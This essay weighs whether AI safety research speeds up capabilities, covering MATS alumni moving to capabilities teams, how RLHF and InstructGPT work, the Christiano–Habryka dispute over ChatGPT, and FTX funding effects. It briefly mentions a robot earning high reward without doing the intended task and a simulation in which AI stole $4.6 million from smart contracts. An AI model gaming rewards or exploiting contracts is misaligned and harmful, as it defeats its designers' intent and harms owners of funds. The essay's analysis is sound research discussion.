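Safety researchers who can run experiments on language models can often do the same work for teams that make the models more powerful. The best-documented cases are the three early MATS alumni who told the program in 2024 that they worked on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

Three answers are too few to show how common such moves are. MATS included only one of the three in its published rate of 1.4%, because the other two replied in September, too late for its statistics. Adding them would roughly triple the rate, to 4.1% (three out of 74). MATS considers that figure misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who replied late.

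Even in a random sample of 72, one such case would be compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 7%. This sample wasn't random, and its categories overlapped because some alumni on company safety teams chose both alignment and capabilities.

The larger datasets don't help much. The breakdown of the 2025 MATS survey doesn't separate safety jobs at frontier companies from capabilities jobs. Clay found 4.5% of fellowship alumni working at these companies outside the safety teams, but that group may include policy staff, and his figure doesn't show how many of them started on a safety team or had lost a grant.

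### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved products. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. This works well in a game with a score, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. The robot may earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

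*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values. The researchers replaced the formula with human judgment. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip they preferred. The researchers trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained the robot or game player to earn high scores from the reward model. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

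The reward model gives each clip a score *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

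OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that the company had trained to predict the next word in a text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired 40 contractors:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the researchers train GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
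2. The model produces several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors rank the answers, and the researchers train a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a small version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should have used only the user's text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

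A safety researcher could see these results as evidence that the model did more of what its users intended, and a company could see a better product that might be much cheaper to run. But the training also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

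Two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He writes that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would turn to harder problems, such as training systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge.

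He had considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who now leads the alignment organisation Resolution, started a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models. Some of the team's members later worked on turning the results into a product, which led to InstructGPT. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

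The dispute over whether this sped up AI development took place largely in the comments on Christiano's post. His main opponent was a commenter he calls Oliver, very probably Oliver Habryka of the LTFF. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He doubted that other companies would soon have done the same, because Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there.

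Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, was designed for conversation, and appeared when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed because he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, including over the kind of controversial remarks that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots.

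Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT, trained with the full method, to a model of the same size trained with only the first step, imitation. Contractors preferred the full method about 73% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but the comparison didn't measure how many fewer people would have used a ChatGPT trained only by imitation.

Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a second test. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and he thought it was too aggressive to be a viable product. But another commenter noted that Sydney also repeated itself more than earlier models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

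The two men's estimates were closer than their argument made them seem. Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka claimed that RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, which would mean that RLHF brought AGI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that all his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All these numbers are guesses, but an effect of days or weeks seems more plausible than one of years, because other researchers had been training systems on human ratings since at least 2011.

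Christiano thought the case against safety-minded researchers who had helped to train language models was stronger than the case against those who developed RLHF. If he is right, moves to capabilities teams deserve more attention than they get. These moves are also the kind of spillover with the worst data.

### Making models reliable enough to release

A company can also benefit from safety work that produces no new method, such as finding a model's harmful answers before customers do. Ryan Kidd of MATS described this effect in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, by comparing an AI model to a plane. He said safety research was supposed to improve the steering, but once people saw that the plane would land where they wanted, they got on board and asked for a faster engine.

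How much an extra safety researcher speeds up a release depends on whether the company is willing to wait for safety work to be finished. Suppose a model needs 100 researcher-weeks of safety work, and the company refuses to release it before the work is done. Ten researchers would need ten weeks and eleven would need just over nine, so the extra person brings the release forward by about six days. If the company would release the model on a fixed date anyway, the extra person makes the model safer but doesn't speed up the release.

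Safety staff may speed up releases more at a company that takes its own safety rules seriously than at a careless one, so a researcher can't assume that strict release rules remove the spillover. This doesn't make the careless company a better place to work, since its unsafe models would still reach the public.

### Safety as a recruiting advantage

In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI for a very similar job at Anthropic. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) took this as a sign that a commitment to safety might be increasingly useful for recruiting. She called Anthropic the main beneficiary so far, and noted that its founders had themselves left OpenAI over similar concerns about safety. She said its reputation rested partly on its research into the inner workings of language models and on a trust whose members can dismiss directors.

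Leike's move shows that a reputation for safety can attract a safety researcher. Such a reputation would benefit capabilities only if it also attracted people who train models or build the company's computer systems. Lazzaro thought that engineers might avoid reckless companies for fear of being blamed for the results, but she gave no figures or examples.

Zarkesh's departure from Anthropic is newer, though indirect, evidence. He ran research infrastructure, not a safety team, yet he left partly because he had lost confidence that the company did good. Other engineers may have joined or stayed because they had that confidence, but no published survey shows how many.

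Even a large recruiting advantage might not speed up AI development overall. An engineer who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI makes one company stronger and the other weaker. The effect on the industry is clearer when an engineer joins Anthropic only because it seems responsible and would otherwise have refused to work for any frontier company.

### Tools that serve both purposes

Safety and capabilities research are becoming harder to separate because researchers in both fields increasingly use AI to do their work. Kidd described a popular plan in the safety field to build an AI that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. Leike calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It could propose experiments, write the code and analyse the results.

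The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that this sounded uncomfortably close to AI systems improving themselves. An AI that can run experiments on making a model honest can probably also run experiments on making it better at mathematics. The plan helps safety more than capabilities only if the AI is unusually good at alignment questions, or if the company gives alignment researchers more than their usual share of computing power. The second condition is doubtful, since OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power it had been promised.

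Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Kidd mentioned a project by MATS participants and Anthropic's testers in which AI found ways, in a simulation, to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The project alerted people to a real danger, but a test that automatically measures whether an AI has broken into a program can also serve as a reward for training it to do so.

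Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He could imagine only one way to avoid any spillover before a finished system was released, and that was to isolate a completely loyal team with huge resources and strict secrecy. His claim is too strong if it implies that all safety work contributes equally to capabilities. A study of how a small, old model represents grammar is much less useful to a product team than a better way to train a chatbot.

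### Three replies

Researchers can also contribute to capabilities from outside the companies, so keeping a researcher out of Anthropic does not guarantee that their work will not advance capabilities. The 2017 paper on human preferences was public, and companies could have used its method just as easily if a university had published it. Start-ups that came out of the safety field, such as Mechanize and Calaveras, also sell to AI developers.

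This reply is fairly strong for published methods and weak for everything else. An outside researcher can't work on a company's pretraining team and does little to help it recruit. Employees also make methods useful sooner. Christiano recalls that his colleagues had to build a lot of infrastructure before they could apply RLHF to language models at scale, and people without access to OpenAI's models and computers could not easily have done that.

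With more qualified applicants than posts, the companies could also have hired somebody else, so a researcher's effect on capabilities is only the difference between their work and their replacement's. Kidd thought that someone else would soon have developed RLHF without Christiano and Amodei. But a critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have done the work anyway, Christiano's version had no benefit for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters.

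That answer applies equally to benefits and harms. If Christiano deserves credit because RLHF came early enough to help safety researchers, he also bears some responsibility for products that came early because of it. To be consistent, a researcher who joins Anthropic has to make the same assumption about whether they are replaceable when counting the good and the harm they do there.

Finally, making products safer can reduce harm even if it speeds up AI. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But more reliable models attract more use. If a chatbot makes half as many errors per answer but gives ten times as many answers, it makes five times as many errors in total.

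Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods could make progress more sudden, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest heavily once they realised what it could do. He thought that most effective safety work would happen when researchers had more dangerous systems to study, so he saw little value in early delays. Kidd agreed that an extra year or two before ChatGPT would have done little for safety, because the field was so small. Larger models had also made some research possible, including work on AI control. One commenter replied to Christiano that it would be better still if people noticed the danger and then agreed not to rush. Whether that was realistic is a political question that knowledge of RLHF does little to answer.

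### What the funding loss would have had to do

The loss of grants raised AI capabilities only if someone it pushed into a company did more for capabilities there than they would have done outside, and more than the person the company would otherwise have hired. RLHF can't be an example, because OpenAI published InstructGPT eight months before FTX failed and released ChatGPT too soon after the collapse for anyone who lost a grant to have helped.

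The middle estimate is that about four people were pushed into safety posts, each a year early. If half of their combined four years of work helped capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities research does, and the companies' second choices would have contributed 80% as much, the net gain would be 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 years of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had about 3,150 staff between them in 2023, so this would be about 1/8,000 of their work in a year.

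An exceptional researcher could have had a much larger effect. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a few days put him among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, though not among the top ten. So even if the funding loss pushed one person like him into a company, it might have brought powerful AI forward by only days, and probably none of the four was that influential.

Capabilities jobs are a bigger uncertainty, because the companies had far more of them and the people in them work on capabilities full-time. If the funding shortage pushed 20 people into these jobs, a number chosen only for illustration, they would make up about 0.6% of the three companies' 2023 staff. The gain would again be smaller, because the companies would otherwise have hired other people.

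FTX probably did more for AI capabilities by investing in Anthropic than its collapse did by pushing researchers into the companies.
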